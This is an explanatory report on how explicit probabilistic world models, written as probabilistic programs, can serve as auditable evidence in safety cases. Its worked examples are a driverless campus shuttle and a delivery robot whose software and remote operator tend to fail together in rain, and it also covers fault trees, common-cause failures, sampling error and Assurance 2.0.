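# Explicit probabilistic world models as evidence in AI safety cases

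## Safety cases, world models and probabilistic programs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It has since spread to aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

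Some of the evidence in a safety case can come from a model, which here means a written description of the hazards a system meets, the people who supervise it and the place it works in, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain. Engineers can write such a model as a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and can take observations into account. The assumptions are then written out, so someone who did not build the system has a chance to dispute them one at a time. This report examines how useful that chance is.

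Safety engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is "the bridge between what we know or are assuming" and the claim.

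A safety case for a small driverless shuttle on a university campus might claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians who step onto a crossing. The evidence is 1,000 test-track trials in which engineers pulled a dummy across the shuttle's path and the shuttle stopped every time. The argument is that these results carry over to the campus because people there move much as the dummy did, in conditions much like those on the track. A full case would have a broader claim at the top (the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route below 20 km/h) and dozens of narrower ones beneath it. Engineers often draw the whole case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, and some follow a stricter method such as Assurance 2.0. Even in this small example, most of the room for error is in the argument that the track results carry over to the campus, rather than in whether the trials took place.

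### Who writes safety cases, and who reads them

Manufacturers of driverless vehicles write the safety case, and a government authority reads it. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation on fully driverless systems. The regulation will require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls this a safety-case approach. According to a record of the forum's March session, published on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters put more weight on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists "a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence" among the things officials will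 scrutinise before approving a vehicle type.

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft regulation, numbered 185, on 30 July. The regulation will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

The United States belongs to a separate agreement, under which each country decides how much of a global technical regulation to adopt into its own law. The draft under that agreement also includes a requirement to submit a valid safety case, according to the January *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A bill in Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system before developing a safety case, though they would have to give it to the Transportation Secretary only on request. In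 June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the bill as the leading autonomous-vehicle bill in that Congress. By then, the House committee that oversees vehicle standards had passed part of its transport package with no major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

The reader of a safety case for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot or an agent built on one, may well work for the company that wrote it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers could use safety cases to make their own high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, and that regulators could use them to check compliance. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its 2024 policy, and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. According to the AI evaluation nonprofit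 METR, California's law SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and allows fines of up to a million dollars each time a developer breaks its own commitments. Such a framework is a policy for a whole organisation, whereas a safety case concerns one system.

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object that much of the work on AI safety cases starts at release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and argues from that. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the case. They also fault a template from researchers at the AI Security Institute for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim.

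Lee and colleagues attribute more of the difficulty to the technology. Aircraft engineers specify a control system and then build it, whereas the developers of a large AI model find out what it can do after they have trained it. Often there is no settled right answer to score the model against, so evaluators compare it with an existing human process that nobody formally certified either. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed it since the assessment. A safety case is still possible, but it depends more on argument than one for a railway signal would, because less of the test evidence bears directly on the claim. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, one of which is model-based evidence.

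### Three things called a world model

In machine learning, a "world model" is usually a neural network trained to predict observations. For example, it may predict the next camera images from the last few seconds of images, and a robot or car can use these predictions to plan. Any assumptions about the world are encoded in the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers without labels.

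In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that a safety engineer needs more than good predictions. A network may learn that collisions and poor visibility go together, but the engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility drops, which is a question about cause. If the training data come from drivers who slow down in fog, the correlation will understate the danger to a vehicle that keeps its speed. Zou objects that operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal links often remain entirely outside the learned model, so a reviewer cannot examine them.

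A simulator is a program that computes how a scene unfolds from a given start. Developers of driverless cars use simulators to test situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage on a road. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that new UN rules will require developers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. People can read a simulator's code, at least in principle, but the code does not normally specify how often each scene occurs. An engineer can learn from a simulator that a driverless shuttle would hit a cyclist who swerves four metres ahead, but not whether cyclists do that daily or once a decade.

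An explicit world model is a written probabilistic description of how a system, its surroundings and the people involved can behave, with a probability for each thing its writers are unsure of. It is usually far cruder than a simulator or a learned network. For example, it might represent a pedestrian by a single number, the chance of stepping out. But a reader can find that number and ask where it came from. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims at mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour, depends on world models that people can inspect in this way.

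### Drawing and conditioning

A probabilistic program needs two operations that ordinary programs lack. One draws a random value from a distribution. The other conditions on an observation, which amounts to discarding every possible run that disagrees with it.

The Oxford computer scientist Sam Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, introduces both with an election. A quick poll of 100 voters splits 51 to 49. What is the chance that the candidate in front will win? In pseudocode:

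```
share = draw Uniform(0, 1)           # true share of the vote, unknown
votes = draw Binomial(100, share)    # votes for her in a poll of 100
condition votes == 51                # what the pollster saw
return share > 0.5                   # does she win?
```

The simplest way to get an answer is to run the program a few million times. Each run picks a vote share, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then simulates a poll of 100 people from an electorate with that share. If the simulated poll gives anything other than 51 votes, the computer discards the run. It keeps about one run in 101, because every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The candidate's true share is above one half in 58% of the runs it keeps, so the answer is 0.58. Practical software uses much faster algorithms to approximate the same quantity.

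Statisticians have names for the parts. The prior is the distribution of the unknown quantity before the data come in, here the flat distribution on the first line. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown, which for a share *s* is proportional to *s*⁵¹(1 − *s*)⁴⁹. The posterior is the distribution after the data:

posterior(*s*) ∝ prior(*s*) × likelihood(*s*)

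The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The `condition` line performs this calculation, which is called Bayesian updating.

The program also mixes two sorts of uncertainty that safety engineers try to keep apart. The second line expresses aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the events themselves. Even with the true share fixed, the results of 100-person polls will vary a little. The first line expresses some epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the right model or its parameters. Here the share is a definite number that nobody knows yet, and more data reduce the uncertainty about it. If 1,000 people had split in the same proportion, 510 to 490, the answer would have risen from 0.58 to about 0.74. The program leaves out other epistemic uncertainty. If the pollster only reached people who answer their phones,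 the second line is wrong, and a bigger poll by the same method would only increase confidence in a mistaken answer.

Parts of a probabilistic program can still be unreadable. Staton also shows programs that draw their words from a large language model and condition on a rule, such as allowing no word longer than five letters. Anyone can read the rule, but not the word probabilities, which are computed inside the network. A safety model that called a neural network to predict what pedestrians will do would be partly unreadable for the same reason.

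### What it takes to audit a model

The shuttle's 1,000 trials show what happened in 1,000 trials. The claim is about people on a campus next year, in weather the engineers may not have tested. Suppose they ran every trial on a dry track. A program can hold both the evidence and the assumptions that carry it over to the campus:

```
dry   = draw Uniform(0, 1)             # chance of failing to stop, dry road
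fails = draw Binomial(1000, dry)       # failures in 1,000 track trials
condition fails == 0                   # what the engineers saw
wet   = min(1, 3 * dry)                # assumed: three times worse in rain
rain  = draw Bernoulli(0.1)            # assumed: one encounter in ten is in rain
return draw Bernoulli(wet if rain else dry)    # does it fail to stop?
```

The answer is about 1.2 failures per 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, so a perfect record over 1,000 trials is weaker evidence than it sounds. The trials affect this figure only through the first three lines. The factor of 3 and the one-in-ten chance of rain do not come from the trials, and the central question is whether writing them down like this lets an outsider check them.

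Here, a model is "auditable" if an outsider can read its assumptions, trace each one to whatever supports it, change any of them and rerun the model, and compare the model's predictions with later events.

Reading the model is the easiest of these if the outsider can get access to it, which depends partly on law and contract. But a reader can miss what the program leaves out or takes for granted. For example, the program has no line about darkness. It also uses the same `dry` for the track and the campus, which is justified only if students behave like dummies, and no comment points this out.

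Tracing each number to its source takes more work from the modellers. The figure for rain might rest on years of weather records and pedestrian counts, and the factor of 3 on one engineer's opinion, but they look equally reliable in the code. Unless the modellers record where each number came from, a reviewer can see what they assumed but has no way to judge it.

A reviewer can also change a program's assumptions and rerun it, a clear advantage over a page of prose. If the reviewer doubles the share of encounters in rain, the estimate rises from 1.2 failures per 1,000 to 1.4. If the reviewer instead assumes the shuttle is thirty times worse in rain, the estimate rises to 3.9. Within a minute, the reviewer knows to question the brakes and sensors before the weather records, and can ask for trials on a wet track.

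The engineers can compare the model's predictions with events only once the shuttle is running. The model predicts about 12 failures over 10,000 encounters. Suppose the campus records 40. If the engineers had known the rate to be 1.2 per 1,000, the probability of a count that high would have been less than one in a billion, and they would have to give up the model. But the program treats the rate as uncertain, and on its assumptions the probability of 40 or more failures is about 4%. That result would be evidence against the model but well short of a refutation. The more epistemic uncertainty the engineers include, the harder it is for events to prove the model wrong. For a harm as rare as a death on the crossing, the campus may run the shuttle for years without recording any events to compare with the prediction.

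## Writing hazards, operators and surroundings as a program: a worked example

Imagine a company that runs small delivery robots on city pavements. The most dangerous part of a trip is crossing a road. The robot's perception software looks for vehicles, and a remote operator watching the video can stop the robot if the software misses one. The fleet makes 100,000 crossings a year, and the company has set a limit of 0.5 collisions a year. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

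An engineer might start with the chain of events that ends in a collision. A vehicle enters the robot's path on 2% of crossings. The software misses 1% of these vehicles, and the operator catches 90% of the misses. Of the remaining misses, 10% end in a collision. In the others, the driver brakes or the vehicle passes just in front of the robot.

```
vehicle  = draw Bernoulli(0.02)    # does a vehicle cross the robot's path?
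missed   = draw Bernoulli(0.01)    # does the software miss it?
uncaught = draw Bernoulli(0.10)    # does the operator fail to step in?
hit      = draw Bernoulli(0.10)    # does an uncaught miss end in a collision?
return vehicle and missed and uncaught and hit
```

The first line describes the surroundings, the second the system and the third a person. The hazard exists when all three are true, meaning that a vehicle is coming and neither the software nor the operator has reacted. It leads to harm only if the fourth line is also true.

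The collision risk is the product of the probabilities in the program. Out of a million crossings, 20,000 involve a vehicle. The software misses 200 of those vehicles, the operator fails to catch 20 of the misses, and 2 of those end in a collision. At 100,000 crossings a year, that is 0.2 collisions a year, well within the limit.

This multiplication assumes that the operator is as likely to fail after a software miss as at any other time. The third line, `uncaught = draw Bernoulli(0.10)`, contains this assumption because it uses 0.10 regardless of the results of the earlier lines. The assumption is easy to overlook because the engineer made it by leaving out any dependence on the software miss.

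### Adding rain

Rain on the lens makes vehicles harder for the software to detect and blurs the operator's video. Suppose it rains on 10% of crossings. The software misses 5.5% of vehicles in rain and 0.5% otherwise. The operator fails to intervene half the time in rain and 1 time in 18 otherwise.

```
rain     = draw Bernoulli(0.10)
vehicle  = draw Bernoulli(0.02)
missed   = draw Bernoulli(0.055 if rain else 0.005)
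uncaught = draw Bernoulli(0.50 if rain else 1/18)
hit      = draw Bernoulli(0.10)
return vehicle and missed and uncaught and hit
```

Averaged over the weather, nothing has changed. The software's miss rate is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, and the operator's failure rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5.6% = 10%. But the failures now tend to happen together:

| Per million vehicles encountered | Rain | Dry | Total |
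|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Missed by the software | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Also missed by the operator | 2,750 | 250 | 3,000 |

The bottom right figure would have been 1,000 under independence. Since 2% of crossings involve a vehicle and 10% of uncaught misses end in a collision, the risk is 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 6 in a million. That is 0.6 collisions a year, above the limit.

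So a reviewer of the first program should ask how the company measured the operator's 10% failure rate. If engineers ran drills on randomly chosen crossings, hiding the software's detections to see whether the operator would step in, they would get 10%, because only a tenth of the drills would take place in rain. If they instead reviewed recordings of real misses, 55% of which happen in rain, they would find that the operator fails 30% of the time. With 0.30 in its third line, the first program gives the right answer even though it doesn't model rain.

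As with the shuttle, harm is too rare to show quickly which program is closer to the truth. The chance of a year without a collision is 82% under the first program and 55% under the second. Uncaught misses are more informative. The first program predicts 2 a year and the second 6, and if the first were right, the chance of seeing 6 or more in a year would be under 2%. The company would have to search its recordings for these misses, since by definition nobody noticed them at the time.

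### Common causes

Rain is an example of what reliability engineers call a common cause, a condition that makes several safeguards likelier to fail at once. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, worked out the mathematics for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has two channels. They sort the demands on the system into classes, such as rain and dry here. If class *i* makes up a fraction *fᵢ* of demands, and the two channels fail in it with probabilities *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*, then

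P(both fail) = Σ *fᵢ pᵢ qᵢ* = (average *p*) × (average *q*) + Cov(*p*, *q*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *q*), is positive when the classes that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. For the robot, the product of the averages is 0.001 and the covariance is 0.002, so the covariance, which the first program leaves out, accounts for two thirds of the risk. The covariance is zero if either channel performs equally well in every class. If rain did not affect the operator, for example, the risk would return to 2 in a million, however badly the software coped with it.

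The idea came from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. This kind of diversity reduces joint failures but does not guarantee independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws its lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, also warns against confusing diversity with independence, since the same disturbance can affect physically separate channels.

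Engineers often know how one safeguard's failure rate varies across conditions but have only an average for the other. Bishop and colleagues derive a worst case for this situation by assigning as many of the second safeguard's failures as possible to the conditions in which the first is weakest. Suppose the robot company knows the software's miss rates in rain and dry weather, but only that the operator fails 10% of the time overall. In the worst case, the operator fails every time in rain and never otherwise. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 11 in a million. Without data on how operators perform in rain, the company can claim only that the risk is at most 11 in a million, not that it is 2 in a million.

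The rain program also assumes that software and operator failures are independent within rainy crossings, since it multiplies their average rates, 5.5% and 50%. Suppose half the rainy crossings are in drizzle, where the software misses 2% of vehicles and the operator fails 20% of the time, and half are in downpours, where the figures are 9% and 80%. The averages for rain are the same as before, but the risk rises to 8.1 in a million. Bishop and colleagues note that their worst case is too optimistic if failure rates vary within a class. An engineer can keep splitting classes, but the formula doesn't show when to stop.

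A published risk model for driverless freight trains shows how much a result can depend on this assumption. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose three detection modules, each with two cameras, one feeding a neural network and the other conventional image-processing software. The train brakes unless all the modules agree that the track is clear, so a dangerous failure requires all six channels to miss the obstacle. With a 4% miss rate per channel, a module fails with probability 0.04² = 0.0016. They cube that for three modules and assume two demands a day, where a demand is an obstacle or a degraded image. This gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures an hour, and their limit is 10⁻⁷, almost 300 times higher.

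Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel in a module to recognise fog or snow and stop the train, and they propose a statistical test of whether a module's two channels rely on the same parts of the image. But they treat the three modules as independent because each has different training and software. If a shared cause made all six channels miss an obstacle on little more than one demand in a million, those misses alone would reach the limit.

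There is evidence against assuming that channels trained differently fail independently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights, and found a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of even the most diverse classifiers. If two channels each missed 4% of obstacles and their errors were that correlated, both would miss about 2.5% of obstacles, 15 times the 0.16% in the train model. The study used small networks on academic datasets, such as handwritten characters, so the figure may not carry over to railway cameras. I would still want a measured joint failure rate before accepting the cube.

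Similar problems arise when one AI model checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the covariance formula to generative models that write and test software, and notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is not independent of the machine either. If the robot operator's screen displays "road clear" whenever the software detects nothing, the operator may be more likely to fail when the software has missed something, even on a dry day.

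Correlation between failures can lower risk as well as raise it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the measured correlation, both steps fail together 6.7 times as often as they would if they were independent, but the chance that at least one fails is 15% lower, because more of the failures fall on the same tasks. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk when one component backs up another, as the operator does for the robot, but can overestimate it when every step has to work.

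### Other ways to write the same model

Engineers were building models like this long before probabilistic programming. The main alternatives differ in where they have room for the rain:

| Method | How it represents the robot | Where rain goes | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Starts from the collision and works back to basic events through AND and OR gates | A separate branch for each kind of weather, or one added event in which both safeguards fail | Easy for most engineers |
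| Event tree | Starts from the crossing vehicle and branches at each success or failure | An early branch, with different probabilities after it | Easy until the branches multiply |
| Bayesian network | Variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each | A variable with arrows to the software and the operator | Clear diagram, but each yes/no influence on a variable doubles its table |
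| Markov model | States, and the rates at which the system moves between them | Wet and dry versions of each state | Hard, because the states multiply |
| Probabilistic program | Code that draws each event | One new line, and an `if` in two others | Easy at six lines, hard at thousands |

Fault trees are still the standard in much of industry. The US aviation and nuclear regulators require them, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023). *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, 2023) attributes the popularity of such diagrams partly to how easily people of various backgrounds can interpret them. The main weakness of fault trees is that they treat basic events as independent.

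An engineer could work around this, for instance by adding a basic event called "software and operator both fail for the same reason" with a probability of 0.002. The tree would then give the right number, about 6 in a million, but it wouldn't show what the shared reason is. If the company expands to a city where it rains on 20% of crossings, the rain program needs one change and gives 11 in a million. In the tree, somebody has to work out a new value for the added event, and a reviewer can't check that value from the diagram.

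Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, describe another common response: making pessimistic assumptions and hoping that they cover the missing dependencies. They object that nobody then knows whether the result is conservative, or by how much. Their own method models the dependent events separately and inserts the joint probabilities into the tree. This keeps the familiar diagram but gives the reviewer a second model to read. Richer kinds of fault tree also exist, but *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) reports that industry rarely uses them, partly because safety experts would need retraining.

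Bayesian networks express dependence directly. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, show that engineers can mechanically convert any fault tree into a network and then add dependencies the tree could not represent, such as a power supply whose overvoltage damages a processor. Engineers can also use a network to infer the likely causes of a failure. In an example with an industrial controller that has three redundant channels, each processor has an 18% chance of having failed by a given time, which rises to 38% once the engineers learn that the whole system is down. A probabilistic program supports the same kind of inference. If the engineer conditions the robot program on a collision, the probability of `rain` is 92%.

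A Markov model is useful when the order or duration of events matters. The robot program draws the weather afresh at each crossing, which is fine for an annual average. But if mud stays on the lens until somebody cleans it, the chance of a miss depends on what happened at earlier crossings, so the model needs some record of them. The number of states can grow quickly. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, used several methods on the same set of industrial safety systems and gave up on the Markov model for the three-channel versions, which would have needed 35 states. They rate fault trees "easy for engineers" and Markov models "reserved to specialists", ratings they say reflect their own experience.

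The fault trees came within 3.5% of the Markov models in the cases where Brissaud and Oliveira completed both. This is reassuring about the choice of method, but every method used the same assumed share of common-cause failures, so an error in that share would have affected all the results.

Probabilistic programs are the most flexible because they can use loops and functions. A program can randomly choose the number of vehicles on the road and then simulate each one, which is awkward in a diagram with a fixed number of boxes. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes restricted languages, in which every program corresponds to a fixed diagram, from general ones, in which the set of random choices can change from run to run. A reviewer of a program in a restricted language can therefore ask for the diagram and look for missing arrows,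 but may have to read all the code if the language is general.

Important assumptions can also be outside the program. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote their detection module as a short probabilistic program, from which a model checker can derive the Markov model. But the step that cubes the module's failure probability is in a formula after the program, so someone who audited only the code would miss the most important assumption.

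For the robot, I think an event tree or a Bayesian network would work as well as the program, and more people could read it. The program is worth the effort when the model needs things that do not fit in a diagram, such as traffic that varies in number and speed. With any of these methods, the modeller still has to think of including the rain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts several of these techniques to advanced AI, and lists dependencies between the steps of a scenario among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk.

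### Computing the risk

The rain program is small enough to solve exactly. It has five yes/no draws and therefore 32 possible runs. Two of these end in a collision, one in rain with probability 5.5 in a million and one in dry weather with probability 0.5 in a million. The computer adds these to get a total collision probability of 6 in a million.

Each extra yes/no draw doubles the number of runs, so 40 draws give about a trillion. Software can avoid listing them all by merging runs that share the same remaining possibilities. Binary decision diagrams do this for fault trees, and Basgöze, Volk and colleagues consider them the best way to analyse ordinary trees (*BDDs Strike Back*, 2022). For trees in which the order of failures matters, these researchers solve the time-dependent parts as Markov models and insert the results into the rest of the analysis. When a model contains continuous quantities,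 such as speed or distance, the sum over runs becomes an integral, which van de Meent and colleagues describe as intractable in general.

The usual alternative is simulation: run the program many times and count the collisions. If the true probability is *p* and the engineer makes *n* runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of collisions)

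The engineer needs about 100 simulated collisions for a relative standard error of 10%. At 6 collisions per million runs, that takes about 17 million runs. A laptop can run a six-line program that many times quickly, but if each run called a traffic simulator that took one second, the job would take more than six months on one machine.

A 10% error may also be too large for the decision. The estimate would be 0.6 collisions a year with a standard error of 0.06, so about one such estimate in twenty would fall below the limit of 0.5 by chance. Cutting the error to 1% takes a hundred times as many runs.

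Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs needed by making the relevant ones more common and then correcting the estimate. The simplest step here is to put a vehicle in every run and multiply the result by 0.02. The engineer then needs about 330,000 runs instead of 17 million.

Importance sampling takes this further by making it rain in half the runs instead of a tenth, and making the software miss half the vehicles in any weather. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A rainy run with a miss has a weight of (0.1 / 0.5) × (0.055 / 0.5) = 0.022, and a dry run with a miss has a weight of (0.9 / 0.5) × (0.005 / 0.5) = 0.018. If the engineer also multiplies by 0.1 at the end instead of drawing `hit`, about 620 runs are enough for the same 10% error.

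Altering the probabilities is dangerous because whoever does it has to know roughly where the risk is. If an engineer who thinks rain is irrelevant sets up the sampler so that it never rains, the estimate converges on 0.5 in a million, a twelfth of the true value, with a small standard error. The software calculates that error only from the runs it has made, so it gives no warning that rainy runs are missing.

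### Finding mistakes in the calculation

More runs do not help with mistakes in the code. Here is one that would be easy to make:

```
missed   = draw Bernoulli(0.055 if draw Bernoulli(0.10) else 0.005)
uncaught = draw Bernoulli(0.50 if draw Bernoulli(0.10) else 1/18)
```

The programmer has drawn the weather twice, once for the software and once for the operator, so the same run can have rain for one and sunshine for the other. The failure rates are all correct. The software still misses 1% of vehicles and the operator still fails 10% of the time, so a test of either average would pass. But the two failures are independent again, and the program returns 2 in a million.

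To catch this, the engineer needs to test how the variables move together, for example by checking whether the operator fails on 30% of misses. Extreme settings are also useful because the correct results are easy to work out by hand. With rain on every crossing, the risk should be 0.02 × 0.055 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 in a million. The faulty code also gives this result if the programmer changes both draws, which is a reason to use several tests.

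A second calculation by another method can catch mistakes that tests miss, if somebody writes it from the system description instead of translating the first program. By comparing methods, Brissaud and Oliveira found that their simplified equations overestimated the failure probability by up to 28.5% when the failure rates were too high for the approximation to be valid.

Checking by hand is still worthwhile when the model's inputs are public. Gleirscher and colleagues put the hazard rate of a single train module at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but a reader with a calculator can multiply the inputs they give, 2/24 demands an hour and a failure probability of 0.0016, and get 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect their final result, which they calculate separately from the correct inputs.

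The strictest check is a formal proof. *Formalization of Fault Trees in Higher-order Logic* (2016) uses HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the general formulas for fault-tree gates. *Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, by Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, presents a framework developed at NASA for proving claims that involve several interacting hazards. Its example is software that warns pilots of conflicts with other aircraft, where the hazards are errors in satellite positioning and lost radio messages. The framework does not assume that hazards are independent, and engineers can add a new one without rebuilding the argument.

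However, the engineers still have to specify how each hazard affects the others. If they fed both robot programs into such a system, they could prove that the first gives 2 in a million and the second gives 6. Both proofs would be correct, but the company would still have to find out how well its operators see in the rain.

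## How a model's result supports a safety claim

Suppose the delivery-robot company finds out how well its operators see in the rain, corrects its program and gets a collision rate below its limit. So far it has a fact about a program. To claim that real robots are safe enough on real roads, it has to defend six more claims:

1. The model covers the hazards that matter.
2. The model's structure fits the system.
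3. The parameters have support.
4. The program computes what its writers say it computes.
5. The result meets a risk limit that somebody has justified.
6. Once deployed, the system stays within the conditions in the model.

If one of these is false, the number could still happen to be right, but the company would have no good reason to believe it.

### How the claims fail

A hazard missing from the program adds nothing to the computed risk, so omissions make the result look better. Nobody can observe that a list of hazards is complete, so the evidence has to be about how engineers searched for them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest a record showing that engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They also want the analysis to cover hazards in combination. For a delivery robot, that might include a second van arriving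 while the robot is still backing away from the first. Reports of accidents and near misses in similar systems can also reveal hazards the analysts overlooked.

Evidence about structure comes from design documents, reviewers who know the system, and data on which failures happen together. A model can have every parameter right and still give a wrong result because its structure is wrong. The robot program that left out rain was off by a factor of three for this reason. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises the structure of a common model of driverless cars, which uses a single probability of an accident per mile. This amounts to assuming that heavy rain is no more dangerous than sunshine.

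Parameters need data or expert judgement, but the usual mistake is to misread good data. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for two separate claims, one about what was measured and one about what the measurement means. In their example from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts were accurate, but they didn't show that the fuselage needed armour, because planes with heavy engine damage had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines.

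A coding error, such as sampling the robot's weather twice, can make the calculation wrong. Tests, a second calculation or a formal proof can provide evidence against such errors. Bloomfield and Rushby say the safety case should also record the tools the modellers used and the reasons to trust them.

The claim about deployment depends on what happens after approval. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Popov thinks it is feasible to justify a safety claim for a stated domain but not for all conditions, except perhaps for a vehicle designed to drive anywhere. A claim limited to a domain requires the vehicle to notice when it has left that domain, which he calls a serious technical problem in itself.

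A system's accident rate can also depart from the model's prediction when familiar conditions become more or less common. Suppose a car has 1 accident per million miles on clear roads and 50 per million in snow. If snow goes from 1% of its miles to 5%, the average rises from about 1.5 accidents per million miles to 3.5, even though the model predicted both rates correctly. The operator needs to log the conditions of use and compare them with the operational profile, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to those conditions. An average for a whole fleet can hide the problem, because a car always driven in the mountains has a different profile from the fleet's.

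### Where the risk limit comes from

The best-known limit in safety engineering is for aircraft. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this means a failure rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the aeroplanes of one modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each.

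Anyone can check that derivation. The flights add up to between 150 million and 1.5 billion hours. At exactly 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% for the smaller total and 78% for the larger. The limit therefore fits the regulators' wording reasonably well for a type with few flights and badly for a very successful one. A reviewer can discover this only because the regulators started from a sentence that people can agree or disagree with. The robot company set its limit at 0.5 collisions a year without such a derivation, so a reviewer should ask why it chose that number.

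Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers, whose accident rates are on record. Developers must still defend choices such as whether to compare the system with all drivers or only sober ones, and whether a lower average risk would excuse a higher risk to cyclists. There is not yet a comparable way to derive a limit on acceptable risk for frontier AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces one approach to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. Such a limit is hard to combine with a probabilistic model, which will almost never give a probability of exactly zero.

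A justified limit can still be the wrong one for the claim. If the company sets a limit per crossing and then makes ten times as many crossings, it can meet the limit every day while collisions go up tenfold. The company also has to state in the safety case whether it is claiming that the expected rate is below the limit or that it is 95% confident the true rate is below the limit. A model might give an expected rate below the limit and also a 30% chance that the true rate is above it, in which case only the first claim would be true.

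Very low limits on failure rates are also why engineers need this kind of argument. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers would have to run a system for around 115,000 years to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour by testing alone.

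### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way of writing safety cases, which they call Assurance 2.0. In many safety cases, the lower claims only suggest the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one has to be. For example, "We have dealt with hazards A and B, so the system is safe" needs a further claim, which they call a side-claim, that A and B are the only hazards. Someone must then support the side-claim or list it as an assumption.

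Next, the developers and reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't justify the claim. For instance, a team may have checked its method for judging test results using last year's version of the software, before the requirements changed. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The team has to answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt after showing that its risk is negligible. The team records each defeater and how it was handled, much as engineers keep a log of hazards.

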